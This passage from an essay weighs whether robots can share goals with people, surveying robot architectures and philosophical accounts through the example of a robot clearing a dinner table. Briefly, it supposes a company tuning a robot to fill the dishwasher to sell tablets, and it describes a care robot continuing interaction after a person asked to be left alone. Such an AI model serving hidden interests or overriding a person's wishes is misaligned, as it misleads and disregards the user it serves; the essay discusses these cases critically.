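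In a filmed example, Jido holds out a bottle to a man called Thierry. If he stays beside the robot but looks away, Jido suspends the task. If he looks but doesn't take the bottle, Jido treats this as an unclear sign that he is giving up. If he walks off, Jido treats that as a clear sign. Ana's walking past a plate could similarly be an unclear proposal to change the plan, and the robot would then save the plate by asking a question. But an engineer would have to anticipate that walking past a plate can mean something, as these engineers did with looking away from a bottle. They report no trials beyond the single handover.

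*Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture* (Devin, Milliez and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Toulouse group developed this approach. The robot keeps a separate list of each person's beliefs, which it updates by estimating what that person can see. Suppose someone moves a mug from the table to a shelf while Ana is out of the room. The robot's list for Ana still has the mug on the table. When she comes back and walks to the table, the robot can infer that she wants the mug by comparing what she does with what a rational person with her beliefs would do.

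The robot's planner assigns actions to both the person and the robot, and can take into account how evenly it divides the effort. The person can refuse the plan, or ask to do or not do a particular task, and the planner then looks for another plan. If she does something unexpected that makes the plan unworkable, the robot replans. If she seems not to know that it is her turn, the robot tells her.

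All this works best when the person knows less than the robot, but Ana knows more. She remembers the guest, and the robot couldn't add him to its list of her beliefs based on anything she can see in the room. It would have to start from her odd behaviour and suppose that she knows something it doesn't. Devin and colleagues also want a robot to estimate whether people are still committed to the goal, but they propose this for a future design. Their paper is an overview and doesn't report how often any of these abilities worked.

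### A plan with interchangeable roles

The plan can be much simpler than this and still assign work to both partners. Lallée, Pattacini and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a Platform-Independent Cooperative Human Robot Interaction System*, worked with iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. Peter Ford Dominey led the robotics in Lyon, and one of the other researchers was Felix Warneken, who had run the experiments in which an adult partner stops halfway. They define a shared plan as a sequence of actions, each assigned to one of two agents. Their example is a game in which the players uncover a toy that is under a box:

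- Robert grasps the box;
- Larry puts the toy on the left;
- Robert releases the box in the middle.

A person can dictate these lines to the robot, which asks what comes next after each one. The robot can also learn a plan by watching two people, as the group had shown in earlier work. It breaks what it sees into events such as a hand starting to move or touching an object, matches the events to actions it has learned, and notes who did what. When it is time to play, the robot asks who will go first. It then substitutes itself and its partner for Robert and Larry, and can take either part.

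The researchers tested the components more thoroughly than the game. In over 100 demonstrations of five actions, including covering and taking an object, the robot needed fewer than three examples on average to learn an action. A robot in Bristol then learned some actions and sent its data to the iCub in Lyon, which recognised two of them in 85% of 20 trials. The team also taught the game in Lyon and transferred the plan to a different iCub in Genoa, which successfully played the game with a person. They don't report a sample of players or a success rate for the game.

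The three lines of the stored plan don't include the game's purpose. A person would know that the box has to be lifted so that somebody can reach the toy, and would skip the lifting if the toy were beside the box. Without that goal, iCub would have no reason to skip it. Leonardo checks a goal before each step, so it would do better here. But iCub's plan sets out each partner's actions in advance, whereas Leonardo negotiates them one step at a time.

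### Formulas for we-intentions

Two groups have tried to implement the philosophers' notion of shared intention more directly, starting from Raimo Tuomela's work on we-intentions. In *Mediating Joint Intentions with a Dialogue Management System*, Persiani and Tewari imagine a person who tells a household robot that she wants to prepare a salad. The robot offers to fry some eggs. She tells it to set the table instead, and it agrees. They have now agreed on some of the actions in a plan, and the robot has to work out the rest.

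In their formula, two agents *x* and *y* have a joint intention with goal *g* and declared actions *O* if:

- *x* intends *g* by a plan that includes *O*;
- *y* intends *g* by a plan that includes *O*;
- *x* and *y* mutually believe that they have this joint intention.

The agents may fill in the rest of the plan differently. The last condition mentions the joint intention that the formula is supposed to define, so the circularity is more obvious than the one critics have found in Bratman. The formula could still be useful to a programmer, who only needs a rule for when the robot should act as if an intention is shared.

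To guess the goal, the robot takes the least effort needed to reach each possible goal and divides it by the least effort needed when the plan must also include the declared actions. It picks the goal with the highest ratio. Suppose breakfast normally takes 4 units of effort but 6 with a salad, while dinner takes 6 and already includes a salad. The ratios are 4/6 for breakfast and 6/6 for dinner, so the robot plans for dinner. As the conversation continues, it keeps a set of accepted actions and a set of rejected ones, so if it offered to take the last plate and Ana said no, it could at least record the refusal.

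Persiani and Tewari assume that every conversation with the robot produces a joint intention. This makes the programming easier, but the robot can't detect when a conversation has failed to produce one. They tested parts of the system only on simulated users, and training took hundreds of conversations. The training score rewards the robot for ending up near the plan that the simulated user had in mind at the start, so a user who changed her mind for a good reason would lower the score.

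*Forming We-intentions under breakdown situations in human-robot interactions* (Guerrero, Tewari and colleagues, 2023) deals with conflict more directly, in the setting of home health care. The paper first defines a we-intention as something in the overlap between the robot's set of intentions and the person's. In its example, the robot intends to remind the person to take a pill and to suggest a healthy recipe, while she intends to make breakfast and read the newspaper. The sets don't overlap, so by this definition there is no we-intention. Yet the paper lists making breakfast and suggesting a recipe as the pair's we-intention, and it later defines a we-intention as the robot's own intentions combined with those the person has shared. Neither definition would distinguish Ana and her brother clearing the table together from the two of them colliding in the doorway, since their intentions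 overlap in both cases.

When the robot's intentions conflict with the person's, the robot can accept the person's intention as a possibility alongside its own, block it, or accept part and block the rest. Guerrero and colleagues prove that the robot's intentions never contradict each other afterwards. This is convenient for a planner, but it doesn't make the intentions shared. In one of their cases, a person in pain wants to be left alone with the newspaper. The program detects that this conflicts with reminding her about a pill, recommending a painkiller and asking about the pain, but it blocks only the pill reminder. The resulting plan is to recommend a painkiller, ask about the pain and reduce interaction, even though she wanted to be left alone.

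To see how such conflicts look to other people, the researchers interviewed 20 people aged 23 to 72 who had watched or listened to recordings of two volunteers talking separately with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The conversations were scripted, and a hidden person controlled the robot, a setup called Wizard of Oz. Fourteen interviewees attributed the breakdown to the volunteers, who seemed annoyed or asked the robot to leave them alone. Only three attributed it to the robot, because it kept asking about sleep and pain while people were trying to read or watch television.

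I'd hesitate to read this as a finding about blame.

 

The interviewers asked about the goals and behaviour of the robot and the volunteers, but not about who was at fault. The researchers counted one remark against the volunteers, that they sent the robot away because it had become intrusive, though it sounds more like a complaint about the robot. Six of the ten younger participants also said that the robot had ignored the person. Because the scripts came from earlier studies, the interviews don't test the program that Guerrero and colleagues propose.

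### When the goal is an instruction and a network

In all these systems, an engineer can open a file and find a goal, a plan or a list of intentions. Many robots from 2025 and 2026 work differently. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in words, such as "clear the table", into robot movements. How the robot responds to the instruction depends on the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training.

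Two humanoid systems split the work between a slower part and a faster one. In GR00T N1, from the chip company Nvidia, the slower part of the network interprets the images and the instruction 10 times a second, and the faster part, which is specific to the robot's body, produces movements 120 times a second. In Helix, from the robot maker Figure, the slower part does the reasoning and the faster part turns what the robot sees into movement 200 times a second, while controllers in the joints run even faster.

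Such networks may contain no statement of when the table counts as clear, partly because of how companies train them. If a company trains a network on recordings of people clearing tables, training adjusts the weights to make the network's movements more like the recorded ones. The measure of error is exact, but it compares movements, so the table affects it only through what the people in the recordings were doing.

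Later training can take outcomes into account again. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, separates several stages of training. The network first learns general patterns of behaviour, supervised training then turns these into something a robot can execute, and reinforcement learning improves it through the results of its actions. For reinforcement learning, someone has to supply a way of scoring results, which amounts to a goal condition or a reward. But the robot that arrives in Ana's kitchen needn't contain the scoring rule, because it can run on the weights that the rule helped to shape.

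"The robot's goal" could then mean the words of the instruction, the results that training rewarded, or the outcome that the robot reliably brings about. These are the same for most plates but might differ for the guest's plate. The instruction is to clear the table, and the scoring rule may have counted every dish left behind as a failure, but the robot might still leave the guest's plate because people in the recordings tended to leave clean places alone.

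So a learned policy could handle Ana's late guest better than a planner whose goal condition someone wrote without thinking of him. It could also leave a dirty plate just because there is a fork beside it. To find out what the robot responds to, an engineer could put out the same plate repeatedly, changing one thing each time, such as the food on it, the cutlery or the chair. This is closer to how psychologists study infants than to how programmers check a goal condition.

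It is therefore misleading to call all robot goals formal. A network is a mathematical object, and anyone with the weights can calculate its next movement exactly, but it may lack a formal statement of success. An engineer can add one, for example by having a separate program inspect the table and report when it is clear, but the program and the network might then treat a plate differently. A robot that uses a language model can still have explicit goals. BALI, the cooking assistant that Ghose and colleagues tested, uses a language model to write out possible goals, which the robot then compares.

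The basic design also has no part dedicated to representing a partner's intentions. Nguyen and colleagues note that work on these models mostly considers a single robot that observes its own surroundings and chooses its own actions. Ana appears in the camera images, and the network may well respond to her, but experiments would be needed to determine whether it represents what she intends.

Nguyen and colleagues' own account of working together doesn't fill the gap. They define cooperation as agents' intention to pursue a shared goal, and then assume that the agents they discuss have this intention. To tell collaboration from mere coordination, they suggest imagining that one participant is gone. If the other could still complete its own part, the two were only coordinating. By this test, two humanoids that lift a heavy module collaborate, while Ana and her robot, who can each carry plates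 alone, only coordinate. The test is useful for planning a factory, but it is mainly about what the task physically requires. By this test alone, Thomas and Illaria would also be collaborating when they move a boat that neither could move alone, even though Thomas doesn't know she is there.

### Human shared intention and four kinds of robot goal

The table compares what people have when they share an intention with the main ways of giving a robot a goal. The "shared plan" column combines features of Leonardo, the Toulouse robots and iCub, but none of these robots had every feature.

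| | Human shared intention | Goal condition | Inferred goal | Shared plan | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Content** | That we do something together, often with details still open | The states of the world that count as success | Probabilities or scores for what the person may want | Actions for each partner, sometimes with a goal for each step | An instruction, and weights that turn it and camera images into movements |
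| **Reason for the goal** | Often known to both, and used to settle new cases | Usually absent | Absent unless the listed goals include it | Absent from Leonardo's task tree and iCub's plan | No separate record, though training examples may reflect common reasons |
| **Partner's intention** | Bratman: each intends that the other's intention play its part. Gilbert: no personal intention needed | Absent | Estimated from what she says or does | Her assigned actions; in Toulouse, also her estimated goals and beliefs | No separate record by design; the network may have learned something |
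| **Common knowledge** | Bratman and Gilbert require it; Searle's we-intention doesn't | Absent | Not required for inference; assistance games assume a commonly known prior | Glances and nods, or estimates of belief to four levels | No explicit record |
| **Persistence and release** | Lasts through distractions; for Gilbert, ending it takes the others' agreement | Lasts until met, found impossible or replaced | Shifts with the evidence | Leonardo retries until a step succeeds; in Toulouse, either partner can cancel | Depends on the current instruction and on training |
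| **Helping** | Partners are often ready to support each other's parts | Only if it serves the condition | The usual purpose of the inference | Leonardo can ask for help; the Toulouse robots can explain a task | Only where training or the instruction leads to it |
| **Obligation** | Gilbert: always. Bratman: often, but from other sources | Absent | Absent | Absent; an assigned action isn't owed | Absent |
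| **Renegotiation** | Either can propose a change and give reasons | Someone has to change the condition | New behaviour or an answer changes the estimate | In Toulouse, the person can refuse a plan and ask for another | A new instruction |

The row on the reason for the goal matters most for Ana's plate. She wants the table clear because everyone has eaten, so when she remembers that one guest hasn't, she knows at once what to do about his place. A robot without the reason can only follow a more detailed goal, ask, or imitate what people did in similar cases. Hoffman and Breazeal quote Cohen and Levesque's definition of an individual persistent goal, which includes a reason. But for each action, Leonardo stores only when to start, what to do, what to do it to, and when to stop.

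A robot's release from a shared plan is less like a person's than it appears. A Toulouse robot announces that it is giving up or cancelling, and checks that the person has understood. Like the child who hands over a toy as she leaves a game, it gives notice but doesn't ask for the agreement that Gilbert requires. Nothing in the design implies that the person would wrong the robot by cancelling, either.

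An empty cell means something different in the last column. Anyone can read a goal condition and confirm that it has no record of Ana's intention. For a learned policy, "no separate record" means only that engineers didn't build a separate component to record her intention. The network may still have learned to tell a person who is reaching for a plate from one who is resting her hand beside it. That could be the beginning of a representation of what she intends, or just a response to the position of her hand.

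### Does swapping roles mean the same in a robot?

Lallée and colleagues call the ability to swap roles the signature of shared planning. They take the idea from research on children, such as the experiment with the basket and the toy, where swapping roles suggests that a child has kept track of both roles.

The inference is useful because nobody can observe directly what the child has in mind. The researchers already know that iCub has stored both parts, because they designed the format. It can swap roles because "Robert" and "Larry" are names that the program can replace. Anyone who has read the three-line plan and knows how the program uses it could predict the swap, so seeing it happen confirms little more than that the software works.

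iCub does have something that the child is supposed to have, namely a plan that covers both roles from a bird's-eye view. What it shows is how little that takes. The plan has no entry for what the partner intends, why anybody wants the toy, or whether either player would mind if the other left. If a robot can swap roles without any of these, then a child's swapping roles isn't enough to show that she has them. Children may of course do it in a different way, and the infants' expectant looks at the adult gave some further evidence of what they had in mind.

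The same caution applies to asking for help. When Leonardo looks at a button it can't reach and holds out its arms to its partner, an observer who scored it as they would a toddler might well record an attempt to bring the partner back into the task. We know that a check on whether Leonardo can perform the action triggers the gesture, but we don't know what triggers it in an 18-month-old.

Researchers can't read a plan off the weights of a learned policy, so they have to infer it partly from the robot's behavior, as psychologists do with people. Suppose they trained a network only on recordings of robots that hold the box while a person takes the toy. If the robot then took the toy when the person held the box, without any further training, that would be some evidence that the network had learned how the two roles fit together. The evidence would be weaker if the recordings had included both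 roles, because the network might only have learned each one separately.

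## Arguments over whether a robot can share a goal

Even if engineers knew everything that Ana's robot stores and everything it would do in her kitchen, philosophers could still disagree about whether it shares a goal with her, because they disagree about what else a partner needs. Some require a partner to be answerable for what it does, or to be conscious, or to have goals that nobody else chose for it. Others reply that only the most demanding kind of partnership requires all of this, and that some of these requirements would exclude toddlers.

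### Whether anyone can hold a robot to something

The philosopher Raul Hakli worked with Pekka Mäkelä on planning from the point of view of a "we", but he denies that robots can, strictly speaking, take part in joint action. He sketched his argument in an abstract for the Collective Intentionality conference's *Norms and commitments in human-robot cooperative interactions* (2020). It goes roughly like this:

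1. Joint action involves commitments between the partners, and the obligations that come with them.
2. Only agents whom others can properly hold responsible have commitments and obligations.
3. Such agents must be autonomous in the sense that matters for being a person, which is more than working without human intervention.
4. Robots aren't autonomous in that sense.
5. So robots can't take part in joint action.

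Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, defend the fourth premise with the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that an agent's autonomy depends on its history as well as its present abilities. For example, if somebody secretly altered Ana's brother overnight so that he woke up caring only about clean tables, he could still reason and control himself, but many people would hesitate to blame him for throwing away a guest's dinner. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot's history as a product of engineering would undermine its autonomy even if it had every capacity that moral agency usually requires.

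Technical progress couldn't answer this argument, because a better robot would still be engineered. But parents shape their children's values too, and nobody chooses their own first values, so Hakli and Mäkelä need a relevant difference between engineering and upbringing. One possible difference is that children learn to question what their parents taught them, but a robot might acquire that ability too. Another is that somebody designed the robot's values on purpose, but it's less clear whether this applies to a robot that picked up many of its priorities from years of living with Ana.

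Nobody would hold an 18-month-old responsible for abandoning a trampoline game, so if toddlers of that age do act jointly with adults, one of the first two premises is false. Hakli could answer that adults treat toddlers as responsible partly to make them so, and that nobody brings up a robot that way. This explains why adults make an exception for toddlers, but it doesn't show that toddlers already have commitments. Bratman and Butterfill also reject the first premise, so the argument is mainly a reason to doubt that a robot could share an intention in Gilbert's sense.

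The philosopher Arto Laitinen takes a middle position. He thinks people can have genuine normative expectations of robots, about how they ought to behave, that don't rest on any commitments. He still considers it a category mistake to treat a robot fully as a person, but he finds the division between persons and mere things too coarse.

Hakli would let Ana keep saying "we". The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can often predict a thing, such as a chess computer, by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. In *Social interaction with robots*, Hakli extends this to a "social stance", in which people treat robots as partners because that helps them coordinate. This seems sensible as long as Ana remembers that she is doing it to coordinate. The stance no longer helps her do that if it leads her to leave unsaid things that only a human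 partner would pick up.

### Unequal partners

Evans, Robbins and Bryson, in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), object to calling machines collaborators or co-workers. They think collaborators have a similar status, or at least behave as if they did, meaning that each is capable of comparable forms of intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. A designed product may pursue its ends quite independently, but at least one person always chooses those ends. They call this relation heteronomy, roughly rule by somebody else. On this view, Ana and her robot don't collaborate, because she chooses ends and it doesn't, so they lack a similar status.

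The argument depends largely on how similar in status the parties must be. An adult and a toddler can play a game together despite differing enormously in moral responsibility. A requirement loose enough to include the toddler might also include some robots, particularly as Evans and colleagues allow for parties that only behave as if they had a similar status. They could answer that a toddler at least has ends of her own. For example, nobody had told the children in Warneken's experiment to put the toy back and start again. But this reply relies on where the ends come from, and similarity of status adds little to it.

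The political half of their argument is harder to dismiss. The person who chooses a machine's ends may have different interests from the person who works beside it. At work, they write, AI is mainly an extension of capital rather than labour, and the employer will usually own the "co-worker". Ana may own her robot, but a company trained it. If that company also sold dishwasher tablets and had tuned the robot to fill the dishwasher as often as it could, the robot would clear tables reliably. Ana might well say that they had the same goal, though one reason the robot put her guest's plate in the machine would be to increase the company's sales. A brother with a secret stake in dishwasher tablets could mislead her too, but she would know that he was to blame.

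### Whose goal it is

Critics sometimes put the point about ends more sharply:

1. A robot can share a goal with Ana only if it has a goal of its own.
2. The robot's stored states are about clearing tables only because people designed them or use them that way.
3. So the goal belongs to those people, and the robot has none of its own to share.

The second premise draws on a distinction between original and derived intentionality. "Intentionality" here means being about something, so it covers beliefs and fears as well as intentions. A shopping list has derived intentionality because it is about milk only if somebody uses the word "milk" to mean milk. Ana's thought about milk has original intentionality because it doesn't depend on a reader. Searle holds that computers have at most the derived kind. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby quote his view that mental states are biological phenomena,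 as much a part of our life history as digestion. On Searle's view, the robot's goal condition is like a note on the fridge that reads "clear the table", so a person can't share a goal with the robot any more than with the note.

Dennett rejects the distinction. In his best-known argument, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you hibernate inside a robot that has to protect you for hundreds of years. It will need to find energy, avoid dangers and make deals with other robots in circumstances you can't foresee. Dennett argues that if the robot's goals are merely derived from yours, then yours are derived too, because natural selection built people as vehicles for their genes. He concludes that derived goals can be real ones. A defender of Searle can reply that natural selection explains how people came to have goals but had no goals of its own to pass on, whereas the robot's designer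 did.

A waiter whose manager tells him to clear a table can still share that goal with a colleague, although he took the job for reasons of his own and can refuse or quit. Strasser and Wilby quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a machine's objective comes from outside, whether engineers write it as a goal, a utility function or a reward. Since the waiter's goal also came from someone else, the important difference may be that he can reconsider it and the robot can't. Dennett thinks something similar about Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He says it lacked "diverse and shifting and self-generated ends", and he would call it a colleague once it could fully join in giving and evaluating reasons. He therefore thinks a machine could acquire the ability that separates a colleague from a tool.

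Learned policies weaken the second premise. A robot may reliably leave clean plates alone because people in its training recordings tended to, even though neither the company nor Ana chose that outcome. In that case, people did not choose everything the robot reliably brings about, though it doesn't follow that the robot chose this outcome.

### Joint action with fewer requirements

The philosopher Anna Strasser, in *Can Artificial Systems Be Part of a Collective Action?*, a chapter from 2015, argues that philosophers have set the entry requirements too high. With her later work, the argument is this:

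1. Young children and some animals take part in joint action without meeting the usual philosophical conditions for intentional action.
2. So a participant needn't meet those conditions.
3. It is enough for a participant to pursue a goal, anticipate what its partner will do, coordinate with the partner and respond to social cues.
4. Some artificial systems can do this.
5. So some artificial systems can take part in a minimal kind of joint action.

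Strasser does not require joint attention or an understanding of other minds or emotions, because she thinks successful interaction may not need them. In *From tools to social agents*, she adds that joint action can be asymmetric, with partners who have different abilities. A person could have a full set of intentions and beliefs while the robot has much less.

Strasser and Wilby also drop two conditions that other philosophers place on any agent. Donald Davidson held that nobody can have a single belief in isolation. To intend to pour coffee, for example, someone must believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids pour, and much else. Strasser and Wilby object that children would then have to jump from having no beliefs to having a whole system of them, whereas development looks gradual. The second condition, from Searle, is that an agent must have conscious, biological mental states. Strasser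 and Wilby reply that living things may be only one of several kinds of agent.

The comparison with toddlers works well against Davidson but does little against Searle. A toddler may lack the concept of an intention, but she is conscious and wants things. Strasser and Wilby notice that people doubt whether infants can recognise minds in others, whereas they doubt whether machines have minds at all. Yet their reply to Searle is only that there might be other kinds of agent. This shows that he hasn't excluded the possibility of a robot sharing a goal, but not that any robot can.

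They propose an "AI-stance" toward machines like Ana's robot, which they don't claim would be an ordinary partner. A person taking this stance treats the machine as fully rational about means and not rational at all about ends. Ana could let the robot decide how to stack the bowls, but she shouldn't expect it to have a view on whether leaving one place laid would be better than clearing the whole table. They also cite Bratman's point that true collaborators must both intend the end, so a cook who stirs the hollandaise at gunpoint isn't collaborating on it. They admit it isn't clear that any existing machine can intend an end.

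In 2023, Strasser and Wilby wrote that evaluating ends would take artificial general intelligence, which they thought was unlikely to come soon, if at all. That forecast is probably now the most dated part of their argument, since language models can discuss at length whether an end is worth pursuing. But a robot that runs on such a model may not change what it does as a result.

### Whatever does the job

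Functionalists define a mental state by the role it plays in what an agent does, so a state in a silicon machine could be an intention if it played that role. Bratman's method allows the same argument about shared intention, since he identifies shared intention with the attitudes that play its three roles (coordinating action, coordinating planning and framing bargaining). If Ana's attitudes and the robot's stored plans together played all three roles, she and the robot would seem to share an intention.

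As it stands, the argument would also apply to a family calendar, which coordinates what people do and plan and gives them something to argue over, but doesn't share their intention to go on holiday. Bratman avoids this problem by requiring that the partners' own attitudes do the coordinating. The functionalist therefore needs the further premise that the robot's states are attitudes of the right kind. As evidence that the robot has intentions, she can cite the way it keeps a plan until the plan no longer leads to the goal, and rules out conflicting plans.

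Bargaining is the weakest part of the case that robots can share goals. The Toulouse robots let a person refuse a plan and then look for another, but that isn't bargaining. A partner who bargains sometimes explains why they prefer a different plan, and gives way in return for something else. An engineer could program an exchange like that, but critics of functionalism would say the robot was only imitating bargaining unless it had something at stake.

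An argument from Butterfill's conditions assumes less about the robot, because the expectations partners must have of each other only have to guide action rationally and needn't be beliefs. A robot that tracks Ana, estimates what she is trying to do and leaves her the dishes she is about to take seems to have such expectations. If so, the robot and Ana share a goal.

An obvious objection is that an estimate stored in a computer is not an expectation. The most useful test is probably whether the estimate guides the robot as an expectation would. If Ana sat down with her friends, a robot guided in this way would take over her half of the table. A robot that had planned all along as if she weren't there would carry on as before, which would show that it had no expectation of her to revise. Anyone who insists that only conscious beings can expect anything is adding a condition to Butterfill's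 list. They may have good reasons, but they need to give them, since he deliberately kept the list short.

### Grades of partnership

Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, think that the question has several answers because there are several kinds of partner. They distinguish four forms of interaction between people and machines:

| Form | Is there a common goal? | Who sets the range of what the machine does? | Kind of partnership |
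|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No; each takes the other's activity into account | People, at least in part | Trivial |
| Collaboration | Yes, and a person defines it | People anticipate and program all of it | Weak |
| Cooperation | Yes, and a person defines it | People don't fully anticipate it | Weak |
| Social partnership | Not necessarily | Not the deciding factor; what matters is what kind of beings the partners are | Strong |

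Schmidt and Loidolt distinguish between coordination, collaboration and cooperation with robots. A robot vacuum cleaner that keeps its distance from people and cats only coordinates with them. The robot Leonardo, which worked through a task that its programmers had laid out, would be a collaborator. Their example of cooperation is an imaginary solar-powered rover on an unknown planet that keeps taking wavy routes through the shade. The scientists nearly override it, then let it carry on, and months later discover energy fields that would have drained it in the sun. Schmidt and Loidolt say the rover helped produce new knowledge, although only the people could make sense of what it had found.

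Their distinction between collaboration and cooperation isn't much help with Ana's robot. It depends on what the developers foresaw, which may be irrelevant to what she and the robot share. Two robots could treat her identically and still be classified differently because one company wrote rules and the other trained a network.

Schmidt and Loidolt argue that we should not call robots social partners. Partners can betray each other, they say, because each expects not to be treated only as a means. A social partner must therefore be something that can be an end in itself, and this depends on what it is, not on how it seems to the person using it. Nobody has explained how a robot could have that status. Schmidt and Loidolt don't require the full moral autonomy that Kant ascribed to persons, since people also partner with children and working animals. They suspect that consciousness is necessary,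 but they leave open whether some future machine might qualify.

Schmidt and Loidolt also argue that only Bratman's account of joint action fits today's robots, because engineers can model it as an exchange of information. In a robot that felt nothing, they say, Gilbert's commitments would be an outward show. They ask how anyone could tell a we-intention from an individual intention except by what it is like to have one. One possible answer is that the two differ in how the agent plans. Hakli and Mäkelä's planning method, which starts from the best plan for the group, looks like an attempt to describe the we-mode without mentioning experience. Schmidt and Loidolt say they know of no such attempt, and predict that any would end up as a view like Bratman's. They may be right, but Ludwig makes much the same complaint about Searle's account of people.

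Their position on commitment also shifts. They first say that collaboration with a machine lacks joint commitments, but later say that it needs them and that a machine can support them by processing information. They may mean a weaker kind of commitment the second time, but they don't define one.

### Ends and functions

Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, gives one of the most recent answers. Seumas Miller's own theory of joint action does without we-intentions and obligations. On this theory, two people act jointly if:

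1. each intentionally does something;
2. each does it only if, and because, he believes that the other is doing his part;
3. each does it in order to bring about the same end;
4. each truly believes that both are doing their parts, and they believe this mutually;
5. they likewise mutually and truly believe that conditions 2 and 3 hold.

An end is "collective" only if each person's having it depends on the other's having it. Two men who lift a piano onto a truck have a collective end, because neither could lift it alone. Two soldiers who each shoot at an armed drone want the same thing, but their end isn't collective, because either could destroy the drone alone.

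Miller then replaces the men with robots. Each robot lifts its end of the piano and adjusts to the other robot, and both serve a single function, getting the piano onto the truck. But he holds that the robots have no beliefs or intentions and didn't choose the function, so he calls what they do a "joint doing". A person and a robot can also move the piano together. The person then acts for an end while the robot serves a function, and the piano's arrival on the truck fulfils both.

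The theory also has trouble with two people clearing a dinner table. Ana could do it alone, and presumably would if her brother gave up, so by the standard of the drone case the two of them may not have a collective end either. Miller could redescribe the end as getting the table clear before the coffee is ready, which takes two people, or say that their agreement makes their ends depend on each other. Either change would also help the case for the robot, at least for a joint doing.

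Miller thinks robots can't be full partners mainly because groups have to keep working out what their ends amount to. For example, people at many levels had to decide what winning the Second World War required as circumstances changed. He thinks robots can take part in such decisions only as instruments, because people give them their ultimate functions and because robots can't recognise moral considerations. He adds that machine learning can't predict decisions as particular as the one to use an atomic bomb.

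The late guest raises the same problem on a small scale. "Clear the table" seemed unambiguous until Ana remembered him, and then somebody had to decide what it meant. But dinner guests are often late, so past cases may well be a good guide. A robot that infers Ana's wishes could work out what to do with the plate without having any end of its own, and Miller's account allows for this. He restricts his claims to existing robots and says that nobody can yet confirm or refute predictions about future ones.

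### Commitments that a robot could manage

Hakli argues that robots can't have commitments. In *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), the philosophers Víctor Fernández Castro and Elisabeth Pacherie work with Clodic and another Toulouse roboticist to set out what a robot would have to do to manage commitments. They start from the premise that partners must establish and handle commitments to act together. As a first approximation, a commitment is in place when one party has assured another that she will do something, the other has come to expect it, and both know this.

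They write that commitments are useful because they reduce three kinds of uncertainty. Ana may not know whether the robot intends to clear the table, how the two of them will divide the work, or whether they both know that they agree. Commitments also create normative expectations, which concern what someone ought to do. If Ana's friend always orders beer and today orders water, she may be surprised but she won't mind. If he keeps his seat on the train while an old man stands, she may feel entitled to say something.

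The paper applies this to Rackham, the museum guide. If a visitor stops following, the robot should stop too, look back and wait, then go over and ask whether everything is all right. If the robot goes too fast, it should recognise "Hey!" or "Wait for me!" as a complaint, apologise and slow down. Similarly, if Ana said "Hey!" as the gripper closed on the guest's plate, the robot at her table would stop, apologise and ask what she wanted. That would save the plate even though the robot did not know about the guest. The researchers described this framework before building it, and Rackham had used commitments mostly while setting up a task.

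The proposal sets a low bar for a robot to take part in the practice of commitment, because "blame" in the paper means any negative reaction that discourages a behaviour, with no moral weight. It leaves open whether such reactions are appropriate. *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, explains that the philosopher P. F. Strawson distinguished the participant stance, in which resentment and gratitude are appropriate, from the objective stance, in which the other person is something to understand and manage. Ana's "Hey!" could come from either stance. The researchers write that the robot's question would make a visitor aware of his obligations to it, but this assumes that he has some, which Hakli denies.

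Another question is what would make a robot's commitments credible. Fernández Castro (2018), in *Joint Actions, Commitments and Need to Belong*, points out that a commitment steadies people's expectations only if it is credible, which depends on whether the person who makes it will be motivated to honour it when other options are available. The robot won't be tempted to leave the table for the television. The value of its assurance depends on how reliable it is and on what the company's next software update changes, and Ana could judge both without supposing that the robot was motivated to keep its word.

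In *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, Brinck and Balkenius (2018) argue that people who adapt to each other must recognise each other as individuals, and they offer a "deflationary" account of this recognition that focuses on behaviour. A robot could partly recognise Ana in this sense by telling her from her guests and adjusting to her habits. Joint commitments would require more of Ana. In *Joint commitments and group identification in human-robot interaction*, Salice and Michael (2017) argue that the concept of joint commitment involves the notion of a group, so people would have to identify with a robot as members of the same group.

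### Ana's robot under each account

The robot is more likely to satisfy Butterfill's account than the others. If it tracks Ana, estimates what she is doing and changes its own plans accordingly, it and Ana could share the goal of getting the dishes into the kitchen. This assumes that the robot's movements count as directed to an outcome and that an estimate that guides action counts as an expectation. Ana must also have matching expectations of the robot, and she probably does if she leaves half the table to it. A robot with only a goal condition would not meet Butterfill's conditions, because it has no expectations of Ana. It might still share a goal with her in some other way, since the conditions aren't necessary for sharing a goal.

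Bratman's conditions are within reach of a designer, though none of the robots described so far clearly meets them all. The hardest condition is that the robot must intend that it and Ana clear the table *by way of* her intention as well as its own. One could test this by offering the robot a faster way that leaves her out, such as starting on the table while she is in the kitchen and shutting the door behind her. A robot whose only goal was a bare table would take the faster way and fail the condition, as Bratman's gunman does. The robot would also have to keep its plans compatible with Ana's and stop treating the job as joint if she dropped out. It would need layered estimates of belief, like those of the Toulouse robots, in place of common knowledge. Even then, whether it shared an intention with her would depend on whether functionalism about intentions is true. If intending requires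 consciousness, the robot would only imitate a partner who met the conditions.

On Gilbert's account, a robot probably can't share a goal with a person. The robot can say "Ready" and Ana can hear it, but this exchange has to create obligations on both sides. Hakli's argument doesn't quite settle whether it can, because he is concerned with moral responsibility and Gilbert's obligations aren't moral. If Ana and the robot were jointly committed, she would need its agreement to spare the plate, and it would have the standing to rebuke her if she went ahead without asking. Few people would accept that. Someone could accept these consequences, or say that owners and robots have a background understanding that the owner may change the plan at will. But if Ana could cancel everything and the robot could demand nothing, little of the commitment would remain.

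On Searle's account, Ana can have a we-intention even if her only partner is a robot, since she needn't be right about her partner. The robot could store a plan with the same structure, in which "we" clear the table by the robot carrying things. Searle would deny that this is a we-intention, because he thinks a computer program has no original intentionality. Someone who accepted his analysis of we-intentions but not his view of computers could disagree. But even matching we-intentions wouldn't be enough to make the intention shared, as Ludwig's example of the three bombers shows.

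### Words, abilities and moral standing

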